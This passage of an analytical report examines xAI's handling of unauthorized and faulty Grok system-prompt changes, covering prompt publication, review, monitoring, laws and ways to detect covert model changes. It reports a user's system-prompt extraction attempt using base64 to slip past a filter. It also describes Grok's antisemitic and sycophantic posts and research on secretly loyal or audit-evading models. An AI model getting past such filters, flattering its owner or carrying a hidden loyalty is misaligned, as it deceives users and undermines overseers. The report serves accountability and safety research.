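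xAI did not explain how someone changed the prompt in May or why nobody noticed at first, as heise online noted in *Manipulation of the system prompt*. The second promise is therefore hard to assess. If the person used an administrator's account, for example, a stricter rule for ordinary employees would have left the same route open.

Anyone can check the first promise, because it concerns a public web page. xAI kept this promise for about six months, with gaps, and then stopped updating the page. The other two promises concern work inside the company, and the July episode is the best available test of them.

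### What the prompt repository contained

By November 2025 the repository held prompts for Grok 3, Grok 4, the @grok bot, and Grok Explain, which explains posts on X. It also held the short passages that xAI places before other companies' prompts in its API. This list comes from *System Prompt Transparency* (2025), a data sheet by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, a page that tracks the repository, adds a prompt for summarizing the results of DeepSearch, Grok's research feature.

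GitHub keeps every version of a file, so readers could see which lines xAI had added or deleted and when it uploaded the change. An X user noticed that the July 6 edit had apparently removed warnings about material from X, and the New York Times re-created older versions of Grok from the published prompts.

The most serious gap was the offense line, which Willison could not find in any prompt that xAI had published. In *Grok 4 Heavy Protects it's System prompt*, a discussion on the programmers' forum Hacker News, he wrote that xAI seemed to update the page "manually whenever they remember to do it". He wanted it to update automatically whenever xAI deployed a new prompt. In the same discussion, Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher known for his machine learning courses, compared the page to the recommendation algorithm that X had published, which he said was only a subset "frozen in time".

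Part of the gap may be innocent, because xAI described the July instructions as retired, and the published history, which begins only in May 2025, would not include a line that xAI had dropped before then. But Grok followed the revived lines for 16 hours, and anyone who checked GitHub during that time would not have found the offense line.

A page of prompts that staff update by hand may not match the prompts a company is running. This matters most for the kind of edit that led xAI to start publishing its prompts, because an employee who evades review to add an instruction is unlikely to upload it to GitHub. An automatic copy of the live prompt file would reveal such an edit, although it could still miss instructions that upstream code adds later.

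xAI also published some changes late. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, includes an update about instructions against misuse. xAI apparently added them to the prompt in late August 2025 but uploaded them only later.

### Did Grok 4 Heavy hide its prompt?

On July 12, 2025, Willison wrote about an anonymous subscriber's complaint, passed on by Howard, about Grok 4 Heavy, a version of Grok 4 that works longer on each answer and was available only on a $300-a-month plan. When the subscriber asked to see its system prompt, Grok replied that it could not show it. The subscriber then asked whether the prompt forbade this, and Grok said yes.

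If that was true, xAI was hiding the instructions of its most expensive product two months after promising openness, and had also reversed an older policy. In his February post about the employee's edit, Babuschkin had written, "We do not protect our system prompts for a reason", explaining that users should be able to see what xAI asks Grok to do. By July the post was no longer on X.

Grok's "yes" is weak evidence because the question suggested the answer. Howard gave better evidence when he reported that Heavy sometimes began to print its prompt and then stopped partway, which he attributed to a separate monitoring program. Requests for the text in base64, an encoding people use to get forbidden text past a filter, were also blocked. He was convinced that xAI had done this on purpose.

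There are at least three innocent explanations:

- The prompt contains XML tags, which are labels in angle brackets, and the website may have failed to display them. One user asked Heavy to replace the brackets with underscores and got a text that looked like a Grok prompt.
- Heavy may have searched the web and found the prompt for ordinary Grok 4, which was public. In that case the user's screenshot does not show Heavy's own instructions.
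- Heavy may use several AI agents with separate prompts, as another participant on Hacker News suggested, so there may have been no single text for it to show.

A display fault explains the answers that broke off better than it explains the plain refusal. Willison first thought the fault was the likely cause. He later added a search as another possible cause and concluded that nobody could tell for sure, because users can't see how Heavy produces its answers. xAI could have ended the dispute by uploading a prompt labeled as Heavy's. The institute's November list mentions Grok 4 but not Heavy.

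### Review and monitoring during the 16 hours

If nobody reviewed the July update to the upstream code, xAI either broke its second promise or read that promise so narrowly that it didn't cover code that writes instructions for Grok. If somebody did review it, the reviewer missed about a dozen old instructions. This is easy to do, because a reviewer normally sees the lines an engineer changed, not the inactive lines elsewhere that the change activates.

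The new checks may have stopped several bad edits since May 2025, but successful reviews leave no public trace. No further unauthorized prompt edits have been reported, which could mean that the checks work or only that xAI has not announced any.

The best evidence about the monitoring team comes from Poland. Grok was already swearing about a Polish politician on the morning of Tuesday, July 8, Polish time, which was before 3 AM in California. xAI says only that it discovered the problem on "the morning of July 8". If that means the start of the working day in California, the abusive posts had been public for hours when only a night shift could have caught them. If a night shift did catch them by 3 AM, xAI took about 12 more hours to switch the update off.

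The team's job was hard because users have far more public conversations with Grok than a small team can read. Such a team depends on automatic alerts and complaints, and the alerts may have worked less well in Polish. xAI's apology thanked X users for reporting the problem, so outsiders probably did some of the monitoring.

xAI's response in July was not clearly faster than its response in May, when the team did not yet exist and the bad replies died down within a day. Outsiders don't know when the team started work, how many people it had, or whether they could shut off the bot without asking a manager. In November, Grok flattered Musk for about a week. Either the team missed this, or xAI did not treat it as an incident.

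### What xAI fixed in July

In its apology, xAI said that it had deleted the old code and refactored the whole system to prevent further abuse. Refactoring means reorganizing software without changing what it is supposed to do. Deleting the code was the right fix for this fault, since deleted instructions can't come back by accident, but it would not stop an engineer from adding new ones in the same place. Outsiders can't judge the refactoring because xAI did not describe how the system was organized before or after it.

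The repairs of July 15 are much easier to examine because xAI posted the new prompt lines on GitHub, where Willison found them the same day. xAI changed the prompts so that Grok 4 would no longer search the web for its surname, or look up Musk's views when someone asked "What do you think?"

One new line required Grok to base its answers on its "independent analysis" and not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. In another, xAI told Grok that for questions about its own identity, behavior or preferences, outside sources on the web and X "cannot be trusted" and that it should avoid searching them. xAI later added the words "even when asked".

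For these two changes, the first promise worked as xAI had described it. Readers could see the exact wording, compare it with the old version and judge whether it fitted the problem. The second line was a sensible way to stop Grok from basing its view of itself on jokes about its scandal. But in that line xAI also told Grok to trust its "own knowledge and values", which helps only if training has given it good ones. The first line covered Musk's opinions but not Grok's opinion of Musk, so it would not have prevented the flattery in November.

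### The repository after November 2025

xAI last updated the prompt repository on November 18, 2025, according to xAI's GitHub page as it stood in September 2026. The company was still using GitHub, since it had updated three of its other repositories that same month and three more in August. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a comparison of nine AI companies, gives December 2025 as the date of the last update. SourcePulse supports the earlier date, because in May 2026 it put the last change six months back.

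November 18 falls in the middle of the flattery episode, two days before Musk's post about "adversarial prompting." If xAI changed the prompt to stop Grok from praising Musk, it either did so by November 18 or did not publish the change, unless the institute's later date is correct.

The institute's list of published prompts was the same in 2026 as in 2025, and the newest model it named was Grok 4. Since then, xAI has released Grok 4.3, 4.5 and 4.6, and Grok 4.3 answered users on X for part of 2026. The page would still be accurate if xAI kept the old prompt for Grok 4.3, which it may have done, but nobody outside the company can check. The missing prompt for Grok 4.6 is weaker evidence that the page is out of date, because xAI released that model in August 2026 only to programmers and in office software, and planned to bring it to the website, the apps and X later, according to SpaceXAI's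 *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026).

In May 2025 xAI had also invited the public to comment on its prompts. By September 2026, the page had 66 open comments or problem reports and 27 open proposals for specific edits. xAI staff may have read them without closing them, but SourcePulse rated the maintainers' responsiveness as "inactive".

#### How outsiders rate xAI's openness

In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute recorded xAI's promise to update the prompts regularly. A year later, it credited only two of the nine companies it assessed, Anthropic and xAI, with publishing any system prompts for their deployed models. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published none. xAI therefore still looks open by its industry's standards.

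The institute does not grade prompts separately. Its experts gave xAI a D for information sharing, which covers ten measures, and an F overall. xAI dropped from fourth place to seventh, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

The institute's entry on xAI gives the company more credit than the institute's own evidence supports. It says xAI "regularly releases the full text" of its prompts, but by the institute's own dating, xAI had released nothing new for about half a year when the institute stopped collecting evidence in June 2026. In April, Willison had called Anthropic the only major lab that publishes the prompts for its chat systems. He did not explain why he left xAI out, but his description is more accurate for someone who wants to know Grok's current prompts.

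Anthropic's record also has gaps. It covers changes to the prompts for Anthropic's website and apps, but not the descriptions of the tools the model can use, or the API. xAI disclosed more about its API by publishing the passages it adds there.

### The risk frameworks and model cards

xAI could have made its May promises binding on its staff by writing them into the risk framework it published in August 2025 and replaced in December. Both versions include the system prompt among the company's safeguards, but neither sets out who may change a prompt or who must approve the change, and neither commits xAI to publishing prompts.

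The frameworks also do not require staff to repeat safety tests after a prompt edit, a serious omission because the published results depend on the prompt. In its Grok 4 model card, xAI reports that putting its refusal policy in the system prompt "greatly reduces" how often the model answers harmful requests. With the safeguards in place, Grok 4 answered almost none of the openly criminal questions in xAI's tests. That result would no longer apply to the product if someone deleted the policy from the prompt.

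The December version adds some monitoring. xAI assigns "risk owners" to particular risks and has them carry out periodic audits. They also watch for serious incidents using internal tests, automatic alerts and public comments on X. Monitoring public comments formalizes what happened in July, when xAI responded to users' complaints.

These documents deal mainly with much larger dangers, such as help with biological weapons or an AI system that escapes its developers' control. The December version defines a catastrophic risk partly by a threshold of more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage. A chatbot that praises Hitler falls far below that threshold. Yet xAI wrote in August 2025, six weeks after the Nazi posts, that in real-world settings its models "do not exhibit high levels of concerning propensities", meaning tendencies such as deception and sycophancy.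 It repeated the sentence in December, a few weeks after Grok ranked Musk above Leonardo da Vinci.

The model cards have become less open about prompts. The Grok 4 card of August 2025 had a transparency section that linked to the repository so the public could see "the explicit instructions that Grok receives". The Grok 4.6 card has no such section, although SpaceXAI still describes system prompts there as a way to steer the model toward honesty and guard against misuse for weapons.

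### Devin Kim's lawsuit

The most detailed public claims about safety work inside xAI after July 2025 come from the lawsuit that Devin Kim filed in June 2026. No court had tested these allegations when the suit became public (eWeek, *xAI Fired Engineer Who Raised Grok Safety Concerns, Lawsuit Claims*, 2026).

Kim joined xAI in 2024 as an early member of the team that trains Grok after pretraining, and later led the development of its research tools. *xAI fired an engineer who raised alarms about Grok safety* (Bellan, 2026) reports that, according to the complaint, Kim repeatedly warned that Grok could encourage discrimination and spread information about weapons of mass destruction. The complaint describes the MechaHitler posts as proof that Kim was right. After the posts, Kim allegedly worked on a new assessment of Grok's political bias and discriminatory tendencies, and planned to present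 the findings in the week of September 15, 2025.

Kim never gave the presentation. The complaint alleges that Kim's supervisor, xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba, called a meeting first and ended Kim's employment without a satisfactory reason. It quotes Ba as once telling Kim that "AI will kill us all anyway". Kim also accuses Ba of misrepresenting a coding model, Grok Code 1, in August 2025 to avoid tests that EU law required.

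The complaint does not blame Musk. Kim's lawyers write that Musk had told xAI to follow the law and test its models properly, that Ba ignored these instructions, and that Musk eventually had to intervene over Grok Code 1. This account is hard to reconcile with Musk's public conduct. In July, for example, he promised to "fix" a political answer overnight.

xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond to Bellan's request for comment. She also contacted Ba, who had left xAI earlier in 2026. Kim is seeking damages, so the complaint presents one side of a dispute over money. Kim's own announcement on X in October 2025 had been cheerful ("September was my last month at xAI!"), but people who have just lost a job often write that way.

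If the allegations are true, somebody at xAI examined Grok's bias after the Nazi posts, and the company dismissed that person before the results reached its leaders. This would be a bad sign for the remedies in general. But the reported allegations do not cover the review of prompt changes or the monitoring team, so they can't show whether xAI kept those two promises.

The suit also raises the question of how safely xAI's staff can report problems. In the August framework, xAI wrote that it "will allow" employees to report violations of it anonymously and would protect them from retaliation. By December it had dropped "will", which suggests the arrangement had started in the meantime. Kim left between the two versions. xAI did not answer the Future of Life Institute's 2026 survey, which included 16 questions about whistleblowing policies.

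## How did governments respond, and does any law cover such changes?

Governments reacted mostly to what Grok posted in July 2025 and paid less attention to how somebody at xAI had been able to change it. Turkey acted first, when a criminal court in Ankara blocked about 50 of Grok's posts on July 9, the day after the Nazi posts. This was the first official censorship of the chatbot anywhere, according to Global Voices' *Turkey becomes the first to censor AI chatbot Grok* (2025). Prosecutors opened an investigation under laws that punish insults to the president, Atatürk or religious values with up to four years in prison. Reuters' *Turkey blocks X's Grok content for alleged insults to Erdogan, religious values* (2025) quoted a minister saying Turkey would ban Grok completely if necessary.

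That did not happen. In September a second order covered the whole @grok account, but Nazli (2025), in *Turkey blocks access to Grok's X account*, reported that it had not yet been applied, and Bianet's *Turkish court orders access ban on Grok's X account* later confirmed this. X removed some of the 50 posts and hid others from users in Turkey. The court's order is weak evidence of how bad the posts were by other countries' standards, because Turkey blocks so much. By Nazli's figures, it added about 310,000 web addresses to its blocked list in 2024 alone.

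### Poland's complaint

On July 9, Poland's digital affairs minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, wrote to the European Commission to ask for an investigation under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, and for "all necessary measures" against further abuses, according to Agence Europe's *Poland officially asks EU to use DSA to investigate anti-Semitic posts*. The Commission, which enforces the DSA against the largest services, confirmed the next day that it had the letter and was in touch with X, according to Euronews' *EU Commission talking to X about Grok's antisemitic comments* (2025). That article mistakenly says Grok posted doubts about the Holocaust that week, when it had done so in May.

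The Commission opened its formal investigation more than six months later, on January 26, 2026, to examine whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its platform. Gawkowski said it had opened the case at Poland's request, the news agency PAP reported. But the European Commission's announcement, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), cites a later scandal over sexualized images as its example and does not mention the July posts. Poland may have helped to start the investigation without getting a ruling on the episode it complained about. The case was still pending in early December 2026.

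### The French inquiry

The French inquiry into Holocaust denial began with a November 2025 post in which Grok wrote in French that the gas chambers at Auschwitz had been designed for disinfection against typhus. The post had a million views within two days, according to AFP's *French authorities probe Grok 'Holocaust-denying comments'*. Grok later called the post wrong, according to Turki (2026), *Elon Musk skips probe as France investigates X*. No known change to Grok's instructions explains the post. The inquiry does not concern the May reply about six million Jews or the July posts.

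Paris prosecutors added the post to an existing investigation of X. *Tracking the Paris Prosecutor's Investigation into Elon Musk's X* (Hendrix, 2026) traces that investigation to two January 2025 complaints about X's recommendation algorithm. Police searched X's Paris offices in February 2026, and Musk did not appear for a voluntary interview on April 20. In May, investigating judges took over the case, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026). X denies wrongdoing, and Musk has called the investigation politically motivated.

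The Paris prosecutor's office (Parquet de Paris, 2026) listed nine suspected offenses, including denial of crimes against humanity "facilitated" by Grok. It asked the judges to place xAI, its holding company, X, Musk and Yaccarino under formal investigation, which can lead to a trial. The office didn't specify who is suspected of which offense. Yaccarino had resigned as X's chief executive four months before the Auschwitz post, so the denial accusation probably isn't aimed at her.

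In November the prosecutors told AFP that they would analyze how the AI works. That could reveal internal records of how xAI instructs Grok. But the judges may struggle to obtain records kept in California, and they are interested in a different post.

### The letter from Congress

American lawmakers asked xAI the most relevant questions, in a letter dated July 21, 2025, and published on the U.S. Senate website. Fourteen senators and two House members signed it, and two of the sixteen were Republicans. They asked which tests xAI runs before it updates Grok, whether any of these look for antisemitism, and whether xAI planned versions of Grok in which antisemitic comments would be "a feature rather than a bug". They also asked which "checks and measures" xAI had introduced since May to stop people from changing prompts without review. A full answer to that last question would have let outsiders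 judge whether xAI had kept the second of its May promises.

The lawmakers asked for answers by August 11, 2025. It is unclear whether xAI replied. The company had no legal duty to, because a letter from individual lawmakers is not a subpoena.

The lawmakers also misunderstood both episodes. Their letter treated the update Musk announced on July 4 as the one that went wrong and did not mention the code update, which xAI had described more than a week before the letter. So xAI could have answered the question about July accurately without saying whether anyone had reviewed that code. The lawmakers also wrote that xAI had blamed Grok's Holocaust reply on the unauthorized modification, but that explanation had appeared only in Grok's own posts.

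### The government as a customer

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the US government, had a deal to give its employees access to Grok that was canceled after the July posts. But on July 14, six days after those posts, the Pentagon announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million, alongside similar ones for Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. In September the GSA agreed to offer Grok to federal agencies for 42 cents until March 2027.

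In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the military would add Grok to its classified and unclassified networks. He promised AI "without ideological constraints". Court filings in June showed that the military had used a government version of Grok within Maven, its targeting system, during the war with Iran. In August, Grok also became available on GenAI.mil, the military's general AI platform.

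Civilian agencies have shown less interest. Federal inventories for 2025 name a vendor for more than 400 uses of AI. xAI appears in three of those uses and OpenAI in 234, according to a Reuters count cited in Gizmodo's *'MechaHitler' Is SpaceX's Problem Now*. The inventories don't cover military use.

No agency appears to have published its own tests of Grok. Outsiders can't tell whether the buyers checked how easily a few lines of text can change the model's behavior, the weakness that the July episode exposed. The government versions probably don't share the @grok bot's prompt or upstream code, so another fault on X might not affect them. The buyers still depend on xAI to control who can edit the instructions it supplies.

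### Would a rule catch such a change now?

Since the May and July episodes, lawmakers have written new rules for AI developers, and older rules have come into force. Some of these rules protect only a model's weights, which nobody is known to have changed in either episode. Others also cover the prompt or surrounding software.

#### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its strictest duties apply to developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue over $500 million, counting affiliates. xAI almost certainly qualifies, since its affiliate SpaceX had revenue of $18.6 billion in 2025.

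Such a developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe how the developer protects unreleased weights from unauthorized modification or transfer, including by people inside the company. The law has no matching requirement for prompts or upstream code.

Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. The law defines four kinds:

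- someone gains access to the weights, changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely

Neither the May edit nor the July update fits the law's criteria, because both changed text and nobody is known to have been physically injured, although Grok's posts about Stancil were violent and specific. Both episodes also fell far below the law's threshold for a catastrophic risk, which matches the one in xAI's December framework.

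SB 53 could still cover prompt changes indirectly, because it allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer breaks its own framework. If xAI's framework required prompt review, California's attorney general could try to enforce that requirement. The framework currently contains no such rule.

#### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations falls into this category. These duties took effect on August 2, 2025, too late to apply to either episode. Providers of models already on the EU market by then have until August 2027 to comply.

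Providers of these models must protect the model and its physical infrastructure against security threats. The act's preamble mentions weights, algorithms, servers and data sets, as well as the circumvention of safety measures. A regulator could argue that this covers a live prompt, especially one that contains safety rules, but this isn't explicit in the text.

The act defines a serious incident much more broadly than California's law does. Besides death and major damage, the definition includes breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. The July posts could plausibly qualify, because Grok spread praise of Hitler and hatred of Jews to users in countries that restrict such speech. A regulator would still have to identify which obligation xAI had breached. The South Africa replies would be harder to classify as a serious incident, since many were just off topic and some doubted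 the claim of genocide.

Two days after the Nazi posts, the Commission published a voluntary code of practice that gives the details. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, under which companies give the EU's AI Office a report on each model, including its system prompt. The office therefore has an official version to compare with the prompt in use, but the public doesn't automatically get to see that version.

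The company must update the report if a change seriously undermines its case that the model's risks are acceptable. An edit that lasts a few hours would rarely meet that test. The prompt in the report might also omit instructions that upstream code adds later.

The code also gives companies 15 days to report a breach of fundamental rights obligations and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. Getting around access controls to rewrite a prompt might count as a cybersecurity breach, so the May edit could be reportable. The July update could be reportable because of what Grok then posted. xAI would make the first judgment about whether either event was serious enough to report.

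#### The Digital Services Act

The DSA fits the two episodes best, because it regulates what happens on a platform regardless of which part of the software causes it. X must assess the risks from its algorithmic systems at least once a year, and also before it introduces functions likely to have a critical impact on those risks. Prompts, upstream code and weights can all contribute to such risks, so the act does not single out the weights for protection.

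Platforms must then reduce the risks they find. The possible measures the act lists include testing algorithmic systems and strengthening internal processes. The Commission could in principle treat a mandatory second check on the @grok bot's instructions as one of these measures. It can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking the act.

But the DSA contains no general duty to report an incident such as the July posts. X probably wouldn't have to file a new assessment before an engineer changed one sentence, either, because such a change is hardly a new function. Adding Grok to X is much more likely to have required one, and the Commission is investigating whether X should have sent it a report first. According to IT-Online, the alleged failures would breach Articles 34, 35 and 42 of the act, which cover risk assessment, risk reduction and reporting.

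X has apparently decided for itself that Grok falls outside these duties. None of its three annual risk reports assessed the chatbot, according to Vergnolle (2026) in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*. Vergnolle examines the legal and technical links between X and Grok and concludes that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, so X should have assessed it. Bellissens (2026), in *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance*, also treats X as responsible for Grok's risks under the act.

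Vergnolle also cites internal documents reportedly showing that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. If that is right, a proper risk assessment would have had to address the team's size, because two or three people could not have watched the bot around the clock. However, xAI may have assigned other staff to the monitoring it had promised.

#### Federal purchasing rules

On July 23, 2025, two days after the lawmakers' letter, Trump signed an executive order titled *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. In December, the White House budget office issued guidance on how to write these requirements into contracts.

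The order bars developers from intentionally building partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them. A vendor can meet the second condition by disclosing its system prompt. Unlike California, which focuses on weights, the order focuses on prompts and discourages agencies from demanding the weights.

xAI would probably have violated the order if it had sold agencies a version of Grok with a hidden instruction like the one Grok recited in May. The company could defend the "politically incorrect" line more easily, because anyone could read it on GitHub. xAI stopped updating that page in November 2025, so it can't rely on it for newer models, but it may give agencies the current prompts privately.

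The order covers only what the government buys, so it doesn't protect people who read the @grok bot's replies on X. It also allows exceptions for national security systems, which could include the classified networks where the military uses Grok. The guidance calls for a way for users to report answers that break the rules, but an agency would need another contract term to make xAI report an unreviewed edit that no user had noticed.

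### What SpaceX told investors

SpaceX had to describe its main risks when it sold shares to the public in June 2026. The company warned in its prospectus that Grok's "Spicy" image mode and "Unhinged" voice mode could produce material that people might see as "harmful, harassing, abusive, or discriminatory", according to Gizmodo, and could lead to lawsuits, closer regulation and the loss of advertisers.

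xAI built both modes on purpose, so these warnings concern approved behavior. They tell an investor that Grok may cause offense in a mode designed to be provocative. In July 2025, Grok caused far more serious offense in its ordinary public replies, after an update that xAI says had unintended effects.

SOC Investment Group, which advises union-affiliated pension funds and owns no SpaceX stock, complained to the US securities regulator about a different omission. It said the company had not disclosed that most of xAI's co-founders left between February and late March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026). The group also cited a March post, missing from the filing, in which Musk said xAI was "being rebuilt from the foundations up". Investors could not easily learn from the filing how many of the leaders who ran xAI when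 it promised stricter review were still there.

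## What do the episodes show about insiders' control of a deployed model?

Whoever edited Grok's prompt in May 2025 needed only access to a file, whereas a newspaper owner who wanted to change the paper's coverage of South Africa would have to go through editors and reporters, any of whom could object, stall or tell a rival paper. xAI has not disclosed how many people had access to the file. If Babuschkin's account of the February edit is right, even a new employee could change the prompt without asking anyone.

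A prompt edit takes effect everywhere the bot answers, whereas a thousand human moderators given a strange order by a manager would carry it out unevenly, and some would leak it.

Users see only a model's replies. *Who Controls the Conversation* (2026) points out that several parties can change a system prompt at any time without users noticing, and that users may then attribute the resulting behavior to the model's own character. As an example, it reproduces edits xAI made to one Grok prompt within a week.

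Before xAI had explained the South Africa replies, the technology investor Paul Graham wrote on X that he hoped they did not come from a recent patch. He thought it would be very bad if widely used AI systems "got editorialized on the fly by those who controlled them". The Associated Press (2025) quoted both Graham and Golbeck, who said such manipulation was "awfully easy" for the people in charge. This especially worried her because many people wrongly treat chatbots as judges of what is true. Platformer noted that X users had spent months asking Grok to referee their arguments.

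### Safety and security

The May episode was both a safety problem, because the model behaved badly, and a security problem, because someone changed it without proper review. Either can happen without the other. If an employee bypassed review to make Grok wish people a happy birthday, the edit would harm nobody, and a safety tester would have nothing to report. A security team should still care, because someone could make a harmful edit the same way.

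*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) uses a standard distinction from information security between confidentiality (keeping secrets), availability (keeping a system running) and integrity (keeping it free from tampering). In May, xAI lost no known secrets and Grok kept running, but somebody had tampered with its instructions. Banerjee and Aarne argue that integrity gets too little attention. Outages cost a company money immediately, and the research organization RAND has already published a guide to preventing the theft of model weights. Their report is mostly about weights and training data, and mentions swapping system prompts only in a footnote.

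Banerjee and Aarne consider insiders "moderately likely" to attack an AI system's integrity. Insiders already have access and know where the monitoring is weak, but they risk prosecution. For someone who edits a chatbot's prompt, that risk is uncertain. American espionage law clearly applies when a foreign government is involved. Other cases would probably fall under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but as far as Banerjee and Aarne know, no court has tested that law on an employee who subverted a model through legitimate access.

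### Does quick discovery show that detection works?

Users noticed the known changes within hours or days, which is some evidence that a public bot with millions of readers is hard to corrupt without anyone noticing. But there may have been other changes that nobody noticed, and their number is unknown. Platformer argued that the May replies were practically certain to be discovered because they were irrelevant to users' questions, and expected later interventions to be subtler and more relevant.

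The February edit supports the more pessimistic reading. It was fairly subtle, since an answer with a few sources missing looks like any other answer. Users caught it by reading the prompt. Nobody outside the company could establish why Grok stopped naming Musk and Trump in April as major sources of disinformation.

#### How many replies would someone have to read?

If a change alters a fraction *p* of Grok's replies and someone reads *n* replies picked at random, the chance that all *n* are unaltered is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of seeing at least one altered reply is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a 95% chance, the reader needs *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) replies, which is roughly 3/*p* when *p* is small.

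| Share of replies altered | Random replies needed for a 95% chance of seeing one |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

The May edit probably belongs near the top of the table. Nobody knows exactly what share of replies it altered, but Golbeck got an altered reply after posting a photo from a dog show, and CNBC reproduced the behavior from several accounts.

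X's users together read far more than 30,000 replies. The public Grok conversations that Fontana and colleagues collected in early 2026 average roughly 37,000 every 16 hours. If the rate was the same in July 2025, a change affecting 0.01% of conversations would have altered about four before xAI switched it off. Somebody would probably have seen them, but four people who each saw one odd reply would have had little reason to suspect a common cause.

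The formula also assumes that a reader recognizes every altered reply. If readers recognize only one in ten, the effective rate is a tenth of *p*, and a change that affects 1% of replies takes about 3,000 samples to find instead of 299. The main difficulty in finding an edit like February's would be recognizing the altered replies.

A tester can do much better than random sampling by choosing the right questions, but has to guess which topic the edit affects. If an edit affects only questions about one company, and these make up 0.01% of the total, a random sample needs about 30,000 replies, while someone who asks about that company may need only one. Banerjee and Aarne consider broad ideological bias the least worrying kind of tampering because evaluators can keep asking about sensitive political topics.

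A company can make a change to its model harder for outsiders to detect. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) considers a dishonest provider that substitutes another model for only a random share of requests. Such a provider might also recognize test questions and send them to the advertised model, so the paper requires questions that look like ordinary traffic.

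#### When no single reply is suspicious

Detecting a political slant requires comparing many answers, because each one may look reasonable alone. Suppose half of Grok's political answers lean right and an edit raises the share to 55%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the shift, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, a standard statistical test needs about 1,560 answers from before the edit and as many from after it. If the edit raises the share to 70% instead, the test needs only about 90 of each.

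Somebody must also have saved the earlier answers. The New York Times avoided this requirement by re-creating old versions of Grok from published prompts, which is possible only if the company publishes its prompts.

Researchers are developing tools to detect such changes automatically. *Don't Change My View* describes a test for ideological steering. To see whether it works on a real product's prompt, the researchers compared Grok 4's published prompt with a version they had rewritten to favor a conservative Christian worldview. The results suggest that the test also works on long, complicated prompts, though this part of the study used only one pair of prompts.

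A more general method tracks the probabilities a model gives to tokens, which some APIs report, and ignores what the answers mean. These probabilities can shift even when the visible text stays the same. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) checked 189 model services from 10 providers every hour for more than four months. It compared each day's numbers with the previous day's and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with public weights, which users might expect to be more stable. When asked about the changes, two providers, Lambda and Nebius AI, declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

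This method would be hard to use on the @grok bot. Its replies on X show only text, and its input includes posts and search results that keep changing, so the probabilities would change even if nobody at xAI had changed anything. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) treats false alarms and missed changes as the two errors a detector must minimize. On X, a detector sensitive enough to catch a small prompt edit would probably raise false alarms constantly. Even a correct alarm shows only that something changed, and the companies in these studies frequently make changes for ordinary reasons.

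### How far is a prompt edit from a secret loyalty?

In April 2025, a month before the South Africa replies, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organization Forethought published *AI-Enabled Coups*, which argues that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power. A leader who attempts a coup today needs soldiers and officials, who can refuse. If AI systems did their work, the leader would need fewer people to cooperate. Davidson and colleagues were especially concerned about AI systems that are loyal to one leader, openly or in secret.

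*A research agenda for secret loyalties*, a later summary posted on the forum LessWrong, defines a model as secretly loyal when somebody has intentionally caused it to advance a particular actor's interests without disclosing this to operators, auditors, users or others affected. The actor could be a government, a company or an executive. These loyalties vary in how often they become active and how freely the model chooses what to do, from taking one fixed action when it meets a particular signal to looking for ways to help its favored actor in every conversation.

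*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* uses a narrower definition, in which the loyalty must also be concealed from the AI's developer. A slant known to a whole company but hidden from the public would meet the first definition but not this one.

The May instruction, if Grok recited it accurately, had one fixed effect, which was to bring up the claim of genocide in reply to almost any question. It is unclear whose interests this served, because the replies embarrassed Musk and often contradicted the claim. The February sentence looks more like a secret loyalty, because it protected two named people by removing unfavorable sources and xAI had not announced it. But xAI did not hide its prompts at the time, and Babuschkin said the employee had only meant to help.

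A loyalty trained into the model's weights would be harder to find and remove than an instruction in a prompt. Anyone who opens a prompt file can read an instruction to ignore articles about Musk, and deleting it ends its effect on new conversations. Weights contain no such text to read or delete. A trained loyalty would also be present wherever the company deployed the model, while the faults of May and July affected only the bot on X.

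*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) reports that auditors who could only question a model mostly missed a narrow loyalty that researchers had trained into it, though checks of the training data caught it. But training data can pass screening and still change how a model behaves, so companies can't rely on data checks alone.

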